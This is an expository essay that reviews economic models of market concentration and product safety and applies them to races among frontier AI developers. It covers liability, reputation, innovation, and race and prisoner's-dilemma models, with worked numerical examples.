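# Does Market Concentration Raise or Lower Safety Investment? Evidence from Industrial Organization and What It Implies for Frontier AI

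## The claim that fewer AI developers would be safer

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales. Industrial organisation, the branch of economics that studies how firms compete, has examined for decades how concentration affects prices and the quality of goods, of which safety is one part. The question of how concentration affects safety now arises for frontier AI developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current capability. Several of them aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most economically valuable work better than people can. Some researchers and executives believe this work would be safer with fewer developers, because each would have less reason to hurry. Others expect a developer without rivals to neglect hazards or hide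 them.

Governments influence the number of developers through merger control and could also do so through public AI projects, but their competition authorities have given this dispute little attention. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that authorities in Britain, France, Japan and Portugal have published reports on the market for AI models, but that none of the reports systematically examined how competition affects safety.

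### What the claim says

The claim is that, with technology held fixed, having fewer frontier developers raises the safety investment of each one that remains. Safety investment here means the money or staff time a firm spends, or the delay it accepts, to make harm less likely or less severe. Delay can be the largest of these. A company that holds back a finished model for two more months of testing may spend little on the tests but lose a lot in sales.

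The condition about technology matters because consolidation would probably change the technology too. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a Forethought research note by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, gives examples. Pooling the computing power of all Western developers would speed up the work, while the bureaucracy of one large project might slow it down. Either change would alter the danger even if the effort put into safety stayed the same.

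The claim also predicts only that effort per developer will rise, and the industry's total effort could still fall. Suppose that five companies employ 100 safety researchers each, and that mergers leave two companies with 200 each. Effort per developer has doubled, but the industry's total has dropped from 500 researchers to 400. Whether that is a loss depends on how much the five teams duplicated one another's work and how much they published.

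People often make two other claims alongside the claim about safety effort. One is that fewer developers means fewer chances of an accident, which could be true even if no company changed its behaviour. The other is that fewer developers are easier to regulate, since an agency can watch three companies more closely than thirty. But Forethought expects that a single project and the US government would grow so close that each would lose its independence from the other. A reader can accept either of these claims and still reject the one about effort.

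### Who wants fewer developers, and why

An early source of the idea is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. In its formal race model, developers trade safety for a better chance of finishing first. The report concludes that encouraging groups to merge would be the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams, though it allows for conditions in which extra teams lower the risk. The closest recent statement is in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), which argues that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts it from safety toward speed. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda describes a corresponding policy of limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they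 have the resources for both safety and new capability.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a developer delaying a release for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious one. Even if every developer would prefer a slower pace, one that slows down alone may only give someone else the lead. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made a similar argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. He thinks the technical problem of safety is very tractable given time and collaboration, but much harder if the field splits into separate projects racing each other.

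Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in the same session. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, and he was very confident that the two of them could work it out. This argument differs somewhat from the usual one because it relies on a few people reaching an agreement rather than on weaker pressure to race. Amodei also has an interest in this outcome, since his company would be one of the two remaining.

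The best-known commitment of this kind is in OpenAI's Charter, the statement of principles that the company published in 2018. OpenAI wrote that it worried about the last stage of AGI development becoming a race without time for adequate precautions. It committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later described the clause as a way of helping others to advance safety instead of racing them.

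The clause supports the claim only in part. It would remove one competitor, at a late stage, and only if OpenAI judged the rival worthy of help. Until then, the Charter implies more competition, since OpenAI also wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any effect on how AGI changes society, and its presence there adds a competitor. The company's stated priorities have also changed. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026) does not repeat the promise to assist a rival. He prefers power over AI to be decentralised, and expects only that OpenAI will at times need to collaborate with governments and other AGI efforts before it goes further.

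Evidence that racing is dangerous does not by itself show that mergers are the solution, because developers could address the danger without reducing their number. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) quotes the same worry about racing from the Charter and recommends that the existing companies coordinate their safety research. Common rules for all developers would be another option.

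### The case for keeping several

Hadshar and Davidson, who wrote the most detailed case against a single centralised project, concede that one project would probably reduce racing among Western developers. They doubt the reduction would be large, because teams inside one project can also race each other and because regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. They consider the effect on racing between the United States and China unclear. A merged American project might build a longer lead and so have time to pause, or it might prompt China to merge its projects and accelerate as well.

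Forethought's most direct reply to the claim about effort is that rivals can also race to the top. Competing companies have a motive to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and to build safer products. The motive to build safer products exists only to the extent that customers want safety and can tell which products are safer. Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows what the net effect of the two kinds of race would be for AGI.

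Much of the rest of the note is about other dangers. A lone project would leave fewer outsiders with both the expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice, and it would make a coup or a lasting dictatorship easier. The effect on model theft is less clear, since one project has fewer security systems to defend but makes a more tempting target. Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think centralising would be bad on balance, mainly because it concentrates power, but they stress how uncertain they are. Someone could agree with all of that and still believe that a lone developer would take more care to avoid accidents. Their question is also limited to a move from several projects to one, which removes every rival who might check the leader's work, whereas a move from five to three would leave some in place.

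Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons, but objects to the inference that a few companies should therefore control access to it. He sees safety as error correction, and argues that medicine, aviation and engineering improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. He proposes a research commons with enough money and computing power to work at the frontier. His argument is about who gets to look for faults, and he leaves open how much a company would spend on fixing them, but his comparison with aviation and medicine can be checked against the record of those industries.

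A view between the two camps is that the effect of competition depends on the kind of harm. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that competition can lead companies to invest too much or too little in safety research, depending on how profitable it is compared with other research. Preventing many types of accident gives a company a competitive edge, so strong competition should encourage considerable investment in prevention. For rare catastrophes, however, the paper finds signs that leading firms neglect the necessary research. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that competition can trap developers in choices that are reasonable for each but bad for all. It adds that competition does not necessarily reduce safety, and that its effects must be demonstrated in each setting.

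### Counting firms and measuring rivalry

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage market share. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* page gives the example of four firms with shares of 30, 30, 20 and 20 per cent, for which the index is 900 + 900 + 400 + 400 = 2,600. The index approaches zero when many small firms share a market and reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market.

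| Market | Calculation | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly (one seller) | 100² | 10,000 |
| Equal duopoly (two sellers) | 50² + 50² | 5,000 |
| Five equal firms | 5 × 20² | 2,000 |
| The same five after two of them merge | 40² + 3 × 20² | 2,800 |
| Five firms, one with 90% and four with 2.5% each | 90² + 4 × 2.5² | 8,125 |

American authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index exceeds 1,800, and they presume that a merger adding more than 100 points in such a market is likely to increase market power. With five sellers or fewer, the index cannot fall below 2,000. If the frontier has about that many developers, the dispute is over whether a market that is already highly concentrated should become more so. Counting firms can be misleading, since the market in the table's last row still has five firms but is close to a monopoly. The index also has a limitation. Because it uses shares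 of sales, it may understate the importance to the race of a developer with few customers and an enormous research budget.

Neither number measures the intensity of competition, which is how strongly a firm's sales and profits depend on what its rivals do. Suppose two companies sell nearly identical coding assistants to the same businesses, which can switch in an afternoon. Each company has a million subscribers and earns a margin (the price minus the cost of serving one more subscriber) of $10 a month on each. If one company holds back its new model for three months of testing and 40 per cent of its subscribers leave for that time, the delay costs it $12 million. Suppose instead that there are five companies with the same number of subscribers and the same margin, each serving a different profession with software that is hard to replace. The same delay drives away 2 per cent of a company's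 subscribers and costs it $600,000. The delay is twenty times as expensive in the duopoly, although the duopoly has an index of 5,000 and the five-firm market has an index of 2,000.

A merger that leaves two closely matched developers may therefore do little to reduce the pressure to rush. The literature review in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that race models with just two firms can still produce lasting races. But competitive pressure can also favour caution, since customers who would leave a developer over a late product may also leave if they learn that its product is dangerous.

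### What counts as safety, and for whom

Studies of this question measure at least three different things. Some measure the money, staff and time spent on safety. Others measure practices, such as inspections, recalls or, in AI, red-teaming, in which a team attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A third group counts accidents. Spending can pay for practices that prevent accidents, but a firm may also spend heavily on tests that find nothing important, or follow a procedure for show.

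Accident counts come closest to measuring what people care about, but they also depend on luck, on how much people use the product and on whether anyone reports the harm. A monopolist that raises its price and sells less may have fewer accidents in total without taking more care, so a fair comparison needs a rate, such as accidents per flight or per mile.

All three measures are weak for AI. Spending on safety is hard to separate from spending on quality, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* observes. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably counts as both. Practices are easier to see because several developers publish frameworks that describe their tests and safeguards. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, evidence that these practices reduce real-world harm remains limited, partly because there is little reporting of incidents.

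Who gets hurt also matters. Customers can buy elsewhere if they can recognise a hazard before it injures them. Workers can leave or bargain for better conditions, and have more leverage when other employers want their skills. Outsiders, who neither buy the product nor make it, have no purchase to withhold. Economists call harm to them an externality. When someone uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim may never have been a customer of the company that built the system. Buyers may even prefer a product that puts outsiders at risk if it is cheaper or faster.

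Liability law can return only some of that cost to the company. Choi and colleagues assume in their model that a developer pays for only part of the harm an unsafe system does to society. The shortfall is greatest for a judgment-proof firm, one that could cause more damage than its assets could cover. A rule that holds for airline passengers, who are customers, may therefore fail for people who live near a reactor, and the worst harms from AI would be more like the reactor case.

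Economists and investigators have studied how market concentration affects safety using formal models, accident and defect statistics, reforms that changed competition in some places but not others, cartel cases, accident inquiries and dominant firms' internal records. AI developers' own conduct adds a short, recent record. There is no single answer, partly because the studies measure different outcomes for different victims. Theory does not settle the question either, because competition can reward a firm for the safety that customers see and penalise it for the safety they do not. Researchers can also almost never assign the number of firms in an industry at random, so a safe industry with few firms may be safe for some other reason.

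## What economic models say about competition and product safety

In the simplest model of product safety, market concentration has no effect on how safe products are. Daughety and Reinganum (2016), in *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety*, call this the traditional model in the economic analysis of law. Suppose that more careful manufacture adds to the cost of each toaster and lowers the harm that its buyer can expect. Buyers who know the risk subtract the expected harm from what they will pay, so the firm loses as much as if it had paid for the harm itself. The firm therefore chooses the level of care that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm per toaster. That level is the same for a monopolist as for a firm with fifty rivals, although the monopolist sells fewer toasters at a higher price. A law that makes firms compensate victims does not change the level of care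 either, since it only moves the direct cost of harm from the buyer to the seller.

This result requires that all buyers value safety equally and can observe it, that the cost of safety is proportional to the number of units sold, and that only the buyer can be harmed. Models in which competition does affect safety drop at least one of these assumptions.

### Which buyers a monopolist listens to

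In a 1975 model by the economist Michael Spence, buyers differ in how much they value quality. A monopolist charges everyone the same price and chooses quality based on what the marginal buyer values, meaning the one who would stop buying if the price rose at all.

A monopolist can supply too little safety or too much, depending on whether its marginal customers value safety less or more than its average customer does. Suppose a monopolist has 1,000 customers and could add a safety feature for $20,000. The feature is worth $30 to the average customer but only $10 to the marginal one, who is barely willing to buy at the current price. The firm can raise its price by only $10 without losing customers, which would bring in $10,000, so it leaves the feature out even though customers value it at $30,000 in total. If the feature were instead worth $10 to the average customer and $30 to the marginal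 one, the firm would add it, even though it would cost $20,000 and be worth only $10,000 to customers.

Spence compared the monopolist with an ideal planner who sells the same quantity, so his result does not show that competing firms would do better. But if buyers can see how safe a product is, competing firms have a reason to offer several levels of safety at prices close to cost. The customers who value the feature at $30 could then buy it. In this case, competition mainly improves the match between buyers and products, and buyers who would rather save the money may get less safety.

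Liability can correct the monopolist's bias. A firm that must fully compensate every victim pays for the harm to all its customers, so the marginal buyer's opinion of safety no longer matters. But firms may try to disclaim liability by contract. Hua and Spier (2020), in *Product Safety, Contracts, and Liability*, model customers who differ in how much they benefit from a product, where those who benefit more also have more accidents. When these heavy users still gain the most after subtracting their expected harm, the firm disclaims liability and invests too little in safety. This fits Spence's reasoning, because the marginal customer is then a light user who seldom has an accident.

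### When safety is a fixed cost

Much safety work costs the same however many units a firm sells. A carmaker designs an airbag once, and an AI developer can test a model once whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. Suppose a $10 million redesign lowers the expected harm from each car by $2. A monopolist that sells 8 million cars would gain $16 million, so it makes the change. Five rivals that sell 2 million cars each would gain $4 million each, so none of them makes it, although together they sell more cars than the monopolist.

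Daughety and Reinganum, in *Markets, torts and social inefficiency* (2006), built a model around this effect. Each firm first chooses its safety effort, which is a fixed cost, then sees its rivals' choices and decides how much to produce. Extra safety benefits the firm in two ways. It lowers the firm's full marginal cost, which is the cost of producing one more unit plus the expected harm from that unit. It also leads rivals to produce less, because they face a stronger competitor. Economists call this second gain business stealing, and a monopolist cannot get it because it has no rivals.

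In this model, adding firms always reduces each firm's safety effort, because each sells less. Making the products closer substitutes has a U-shaped effect. At first it only shrinks each firm's sales, so safety effort falls. As the products become nearly interchangeable, business stealing grows strong enough to raise safety effort again, but never back to the monopolist's level.

The model's equations show how large the two effects are. Let n be the number of firms, and let s measure how alike the products are, from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for perfect substitutes. At any given level of safety, the return that a firm earns on a little more effort, as a share of the monopolist's return, is

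2 × [(2 − s)(2 + (n − 1)s) + (n − 1)s²] ÷ [(2 − s)(2 + (n − 1)s)²].

| Similarity of products (s) | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 85% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 54% |
| 1 | 89% | 56% |

The upturn at the bottom of each column is slight. Going from two firms to five changes each firm's effort far more than going from fairly similar products to identical ones. This is the clearest support in the product-safety literature for the claim that firms take more care when there are fewer of them. But the result concerns effort per firm, and five firms that each make half the effort of a single firm still spend more in total.

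Firms can also spend too much on safety. Daughety and Reinganum compare firms' choices with those of a planner who sets safety but not the number of firms or their output. When there are more than two firms and their products are close enough substitutes, the firms spend more on safety than the planner would, because taking a rival's customers benefits the firm but not society. Underinvestment becomes more likely if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities, because a rival responds to a safer competitor by cutting its price.

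*Product Liability Influences Incentives for Horizontal Mergers* (Cosnita-Langlais, Friehe and Langlais, 2024) applies the fixed-cost idea to mergers. When some firms in the model merge, total output falls and the price rises, but each remaining firm sells more and so chooses a safer product. Buyers in the model can also misjudge the risk. If they perceive only 60 per cent of the true harm and the law gives them no compensation, the firm behaves as if the harm were 60 per cent of its real size. Full compensation makes the firm take all of the harm into account. It also makes mergers more attractive to firms when buyers underestimate risk, so liability rules can change concentration as well as safety.

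Liability matters most when the victims are outsiders who do not buy the product. Daughety and Reinganum mention leaks from Conoco petrol stations into the groundwater near about fifty American communities. Motorists gain little from a thicker storage tank, so they will not pay more for petrol to get one. The company has a reason to install one only to the extent that it must compensate the neighbours. When a product exposes many outsiders to harm that nobody fully compensates, firms in the model always invest too little in safety, however many firms compete. Making them liable for more of this harm does not always make the product safer. If extra safety effort would hardly reduce the compensation they owe, firms respond to the added liability by reducing both output and safety.

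### Reputation and the value of future sales

Business stealing requires buyers who can see which product is safer. Often they cannot tell before they buy, and they may not find out for years. A seller then stays careful for fear of losing future business. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when this fear is strong enough to maintain quality. They assumed that no court enforces promises of quality, but that every buyer learns when a firm cheats, so a firm that cheats one buyer loses all buyers who want high quality.

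Even if buyers stop buying from a firm that cheats on quality, firms always cheat when competition has pushed the price of the good product down to its cost. An honest firm makes no profit on future sales at that price, so it loses nothing when they disappear, while cheating brings a profit now. Buyers foresee this and will pay only for the minimum quality that they can check for themselves. Firms produce carefully only if the price stays above cost, and Klein and Leffler liken the difference to "protection money" that buyers pay to the firm.

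A comparison of two present values gives the size of the margin. Suppose that a safe unit costs $10 to make and an unsafe one $7, and that a firm sells one unit a year at a margin of m dollars over the safe cost. The interest rate r is 10 per cent a year. An honest firm earns m every year for ever, which is worth m/r today. A cheat earns m + 3 a year until buyers find out, and nothing after that. If discovery comes at a rate of d a year, the risk of it reduces the value of later profits in the same way as interest does, so the cheat's profits are worth (m + 3)/(r + d). Honesty pays if

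m/r ≥ (m + 3)/(r + d).

Multiplying both sides by r(r + d) gives m(r + d) ≥ r(m + 3). The product rm appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves md ≥ 3r, or

m ≥ (r/d) × 3.

If discovery takes a year on average, d is 1 and a margin of $0.30 is enough. If it takes twenty years, d is 0.05 and the margin must be $6, so the product has to sell for $16, or 60 per cent above its cost. When a hazard appears only in rare accidents, therefore, firms must earn large margins before reputation can restrain them.

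Carl Shapiro finds the same relation in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983), where high-quality goods must sell above cost to keep firms from cutting quality before buyers notice. In his earlier working paper, *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980), if buyers discover quality after one period, the premium equals the interest rate times the cost saved by cutting quality. The premium rises as discovery becomes less likely, and he gives safety features as an example of what buyers may fail to detect even after purchase.

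Concentration affects this condition in several ways, and the effects do not all go in the same direction. Fewer sellers usually means higher margins, which makes honesty more valuable. Larger firms may also get caught sooner. Suppose the unsafe version causes a telltale accident once in every million units. A firm that sells 50,000 units a year can expect one every twenty years, while a firm that sells a million can expect one a year. In the example, that difference reduces the necessary margin from $6 to $0.30.

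But buyers can punish a firm for cheating only if they can buy elsewhere. Suppose a dominant firm returns to safe production after it is caught and keeps 80 per cent of its customers. It then loses a fifth of its future profits instead of all of them, so the margin needed to deter cheating is five times as large, or $30 when discovery takes twenty years. A monopolist may have that margin. If it does not, reputation restrains it less than it restrains a smaller firm whose customers can leave.

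Margins can stay high even when there are many sellers. In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers who know what careful production costs refuse suspiciously cheap offers, so competition does not push prices below the level that keeps firms honest. New firms still enter and compete away the profit by spending on shop fittings, signs and advertising. This spending works as collateral because firms could not resell these things if they lost their customers. In Shapiro's model, many small firms likewise have good reputations and no market power, because each newcomer must first sell its careful work at the price of the cheapest product. Both results depend on buyers being well informed. If buyers do not know what safety costs, they may see a low price as a bargain, and competition can push margins below the level needed to sustain reputations.

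Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, study reputation among a limited number of firms whose products suit different buyers. Making the products more alike weakens the reputation motive. The working-paper version, Chen and Hua (2015), explains that closer competition lowers the price and leaves each firm with less to protect. On the rising part of Daughety and Reinganum's curve, by contrast, closer substitutes lead to more safety. The results differ because buyers in Daughety and Reinganum's model observe safety and can reward it at once, whereas Chen and Hua's firms are rewarded later, through reputation.

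Adding firms has a less certain effect in Chen and Hua's model. Each firm has less future profit to protect, but its gain from skimping on safety can rise or fall. Chen and Hua conclude that the relationship between competition and liability depends on how one measures competition.

Liability lowers the margin needed to keep a firm honest. If a court makes the firm in the example pay an expected $2 a year for selling the unsafe unit, cheating saves $1 instead of $3, and the margin needed at the slow rate of discovery falls from $6 to $2. Once the expected payment reaches $3, cheating saves nothing and no margin is needed. Chen and Hua find that, for this reason, firms with less differentiated products should bear more liability. They do not recommend full liability in every case, because buyers who expect complete compensation may take less care. Minimum standards also reduce what a firm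 saves by cheating. If a regulator bans any version that costs less than $9 to make, cheating again saves only $1.

The necessary margin also depends on future sales. A firm whose sales will grow has more to lose, and in the example growth of 5 per cent a year halves the margin. Klein and Leffler show that no margin will keep a firm honest if everyone knows it will soon close, because it has no future sales to protect.

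### Innovation and mergers

Some safety improvements are inventions, such as a battery that cannot catch fire. Economists have studied competition's effect on invention for much longer than its effect on safety. *Market Structure and Investments* (Lefouili and Madio, 2024) reviews the results.

In 1962 Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a firm in a competitive market, because part of the profit from an innovation replaces profit the monopolist already earns. If a safer battery would earn its maker $100 million a year, a monopolist already earning $70 million from the old battery would gain $30 million, while a newcomer would gain the full $100 million. Joseph Schumpeter had argued in 1942 that market power encourages innovation. If rivals could copy the battery within months and undercut its price, its inventor would not recover the cost of the research.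 Lefouili and Madio point out that the two arguments are compatible, because Arrow's is about competition before the invention and Schumpeter's is about competition after it.

Philippe Aghion and co-authors combined both effects in 2005 and predicted an inverted U, in which innovation is highest at an intermediate level of competition. When competition is intense, firms with similar technology innovate to get ahead of each other. A firm that has fallen behind has little reason to innovate, because competition would take away its profit once it caught up. They found this pattern among about 300 British manufacturers between 1973 and 1994. They measured innovation by patents, weighted by citations from later patents, and competition by profit margins, with lower margins indicating more competition.

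Later tests have produced conflicting results. A study of American manufacturers by Aamir Hashmi found a small negative relationship between competition and innovation, while another study, reported by Lefouili and Madio, found a positive one. In a 2018 laboratory experiment, researchers set the level of competition themselves, which avoided the problem that innovation also changes market structure. Fiercer competition made players who were tied invest more in research and players who had fallen behind invest less. This supports the mechanism but cannot show where a real industry sits on the curve.

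The inverted-U relationship between competition and innovation is at best indirect evidence about safety. A patent for a better airbag counts the same as one for a faster engine, and innovation can create hazards as well as remove them. Race models cover the case where faster development makes a product less safe.

Research on mergers distinguishes investment that improves quality from investment that cuts production costs. When a firm improves its product, it draws customers from rivals even if no price changes. If it merges with one of those rivals, the sales it takes from that rival become its own losses, so it has less reason to improve the product. Cutting production costs, by contrast, affects rivals only through prices. By this reasoning, a merger should most reduce investment in safety that buyers can see. Safety work that only lowers a company's own liability bills resembles a cost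 reduction, and a merger may even encourage it by spreading the expense over more sales.

Pharmaceutical firms have bought small competitors and shut down their projects, which economists call killer acquisitions. But banning larger companies from buying start-ups could also reduce the number of new ideas, because some start-ups enter a market only in the hope of being bought.

### When competition rewards breaking the law

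The reputation condition extends easily to a firm that saves money by breaking a safety law. Suppose that the law requires the $10 version of the product, and that a firm caught selling the $7 version loses its customers and pays a fine of F dollars for each unit of its yearly sales. The cheat's profits are now worth (m + 3 − dF)/(r + d), and the same algebra as before shows that obeying the law pays if

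d × (m/r + F) ≥ 3.

The yearly chance of getting caught, multiplied by everything the firm would then lose, must be at least as large as the yearly saving. That loss can come from future profit, fines, or both. With d at 0.05, the two must add up to $60 a unit. A firm with a margin of $6 has $60 of future profit at stake, so no fine is necessary. At a margin of $3, the fine must be $30. If competition has removed the margin, the fine must be $60, which is six times the cost of the product.

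Competition can also spread violations from one firm to the next. Suppose enforcement is weak and costs a violator only $1 a year per unit on average. Violators then break even at a price of $8, and if enough of them cut their prices to that level, a law-abiding firm loses $2 on every unit. It must copy them, leave the market or find buyers who will pay more for proof of compliance. A monopolist has no rival to undercut it, but it will still violate the rules to save $3 per unit if it expects to escape detection or to keep its customers if caught.

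Rivals may also make violations harder to hide. A competitor that loses sales to a cheat has a reason to test the cheat's product and report any violation. If this raises the rate of discovery from 0.05 to 0.5 a year, the combined loss needed to deter a violation falls from $60 to $6. The effect of competition on lawbreaking therefore depends on whether rivals can detect violations and whether they would rather expose a cheat than imitate one.

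Some deliberate violations of safety standards have nothing to do with competitive pressure. Under a negligence rule, a firm must compensate its victims only if it falls short of the legal standard of care. Cosnita-Langlais and colleagues find that firms choose to fall short when buyers overestimate the risk. Buyers will pay more for a product if they expect to be compensated for harm, and when they overestimate the risk, the extra they pay exceeds what the firm pays in compensation. Daughety and Reinganum's 2016 chapter describes a similar result for a monopolist whose product causes harm that grows faster than its number of users.

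### The assumptions that decide the direction

Of the mechanisms covered here, only fixed costs consistently favour having fewer firms, at least when safety is measured by effort per firm. For the others, whether concentration raises or lowers safety investment depends on four assumptions, and a merger can change several of them at once.

| Assumption | More competition tends to raise safety if | More competition tends to lower safety if |
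|---|---|---|
| Whether buyers see safety | they can compare products before buying, so a safer one wins sales | they cannot, so a cheaper one wins sales |
| Size of margins | careful firms still earn enough on future sales to fear losing them | prices fall so close to cost that they have little to lose |
| Liability | firms pay for the harm they cause, including harm to outsiders | victims bear the harm, so a firm that skimps can undercut a careful one |
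| Time to detection | rivals, buyers or inspectors expose hidden hazards quickly | hazards stay hidden for decades |

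## Models of AI developers racing each other

In race models, the first developer to finish takes most or all of a large prize, and an accident by any developer harms all of them, along with everyone else. A developer that cuts its precautions therefore gets the full increase in its chance of winning but bears only part of the added danger. In an ordinary product market, a company that falls behind sells less but can stay in business and catch up, and the fear of losing future customers can keep it careful. That fear matters less in a race, where a single win decides which developers will have customers at all.

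### Capability, precautions and enmity

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, n teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of precautions s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus precautions wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team does not care which team succeeds, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

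The maximum skill level, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. If µ is 1, abandoning all precautions helps a team as much as moving from the lowest possible skill to the highest. If µ is 10, it makes up only a tenth of that gap.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, so that all take the same precautions. A team that lowers its own s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by about x/µ. Beating a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is x × se/µ. The cost arises only if the team would have won anyway, which has a probability of 1/n, so it comes to x/n. Setting the gain equal to the cost gives

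s = µ/(en),

or complete safety if µ is at least en. Extra teams lower s because each team becomes less likely to build the AI that its own recklessness would spoil, while the gain from getting ahead stays the same. Enmity has the same weight in the formula as the number of teams. Halving the hostility among four teams makes them as careful as merging them into two would.

Similar formulas cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 1, they give these chances of disaster:

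| What each team knows | Number of teams | µ = 1 | µ = 4 | µ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 2 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 2 | 67% | 8% | 1.3% |
| Its own capability | 5 | 83% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 2 | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Everyone's capability | 5 | 83% | 45% | 22% |

Extra teams usually add danger, except in a race where teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, going from two teams to five lowers the risk once µ, the importance of skill, exceeds about 7.3, or about 3.8 if enmity is 0.5. This happens because only weak teams take risks in such a race, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

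Information tends to raise the danger because it shows teams when recklessness would benefit them. If capabilities are public, the leading team takes only the precautions that its lead over the runner-up allows. That lead averages a third of µ with two teams and a sixth of µ with five. But public information can be safer than private information. With two teams, µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

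The finding about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. A "decisiveness" parameter sets how much a lead matters. When it is 1, a state with a lead of 0.1 wins 52 per cent of the time, and when it is 50, the same lead gives it a 99 per cent chance. They find that public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In other races, the danger that states learn they are close matters less than the benefit when they learn the gap is too wide for the race to be worth running. They also allow the loser to cause a disaster. The more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each state then relies partly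 on the other's care.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes into speed, so development accelerates and AGI is more likely to be catastrophic if it arrives.

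In the model, achieving AGI has a positive expected payoff for the firms if the market is smaller than a critical size. In larger markets, the firms race even though the expected value is negative. Dziuda told the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win.

An example separate from their model illustrates this reasoning. Suppose that AGI has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that costs every company $500 billion, and otherwise earns its builder $100 billion. A company without rivals would expect to gain $80 billion and lose $100 billion, so it would not build AGI. If an equally strong rival is already building it, staying out has an expected cost of $100 billion. Joining gives the company half the chance of earning the $100 billion, which reduces its expected loss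 to $60 billion. It therefore joins, although both companies would be better off if neither built AGI.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is below or above the critical size. Below it, extra resources can make AGI safer because developers can do more safety work alongside their capability work. Above it, extra resources make AGI more dangerous. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in a crowded market but increase it in a concentrated one.

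Consolidation improves welfare in some of the environments studied, and so do two policies that leave the existing firms in place. If one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer approach, its competitors slow down too. A public project that prioritizes safety over speed can have a similar effect on private developers.

The result about fragmentation holds the industry's total resources fixed. That fits a merger in which the new company keeps both budgets and all the chips. It fits less well when a new developer brings its own investors, because the industry's total resources then grow along with the number of firms. A merger could also reduce the total if investors give the combined company less money than they gave the separate ones.

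### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected than if both did. The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) applies this idea to two countries. Each chooses whether to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to go faster and pay less attention to reducing risk. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk of haste, countries tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so the countries can choose only how to race.

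If developers can also choose not to build, the kind of game they are in depends on how likely a catastrophe is. The next table extends the two-company example to lower risks and shows one company's expected payoff in billions of dollars.

| Chance of catastrophe | Rival waits: build / wait | Rival builds: build / wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70 / 0 | 22.5 / −25 |
| 10% | 40 / 0 | −5 / −50 |
| 20% | −20 / 0 | −60 / −100 |

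At a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe, both companies prefer racing to waiting. At 10 per cent they are in a prisoner's dilemma: each does better by racing whatever its rival does, but both end up worse off than if both had waited. At 20 per cent, a company that expects its rival to wait prefers to wait too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only together and will hunt hares instead if they doubt one another. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma occurs only between about 9 and 17 per cent. A larger loss from catastrophe would lower both limits.

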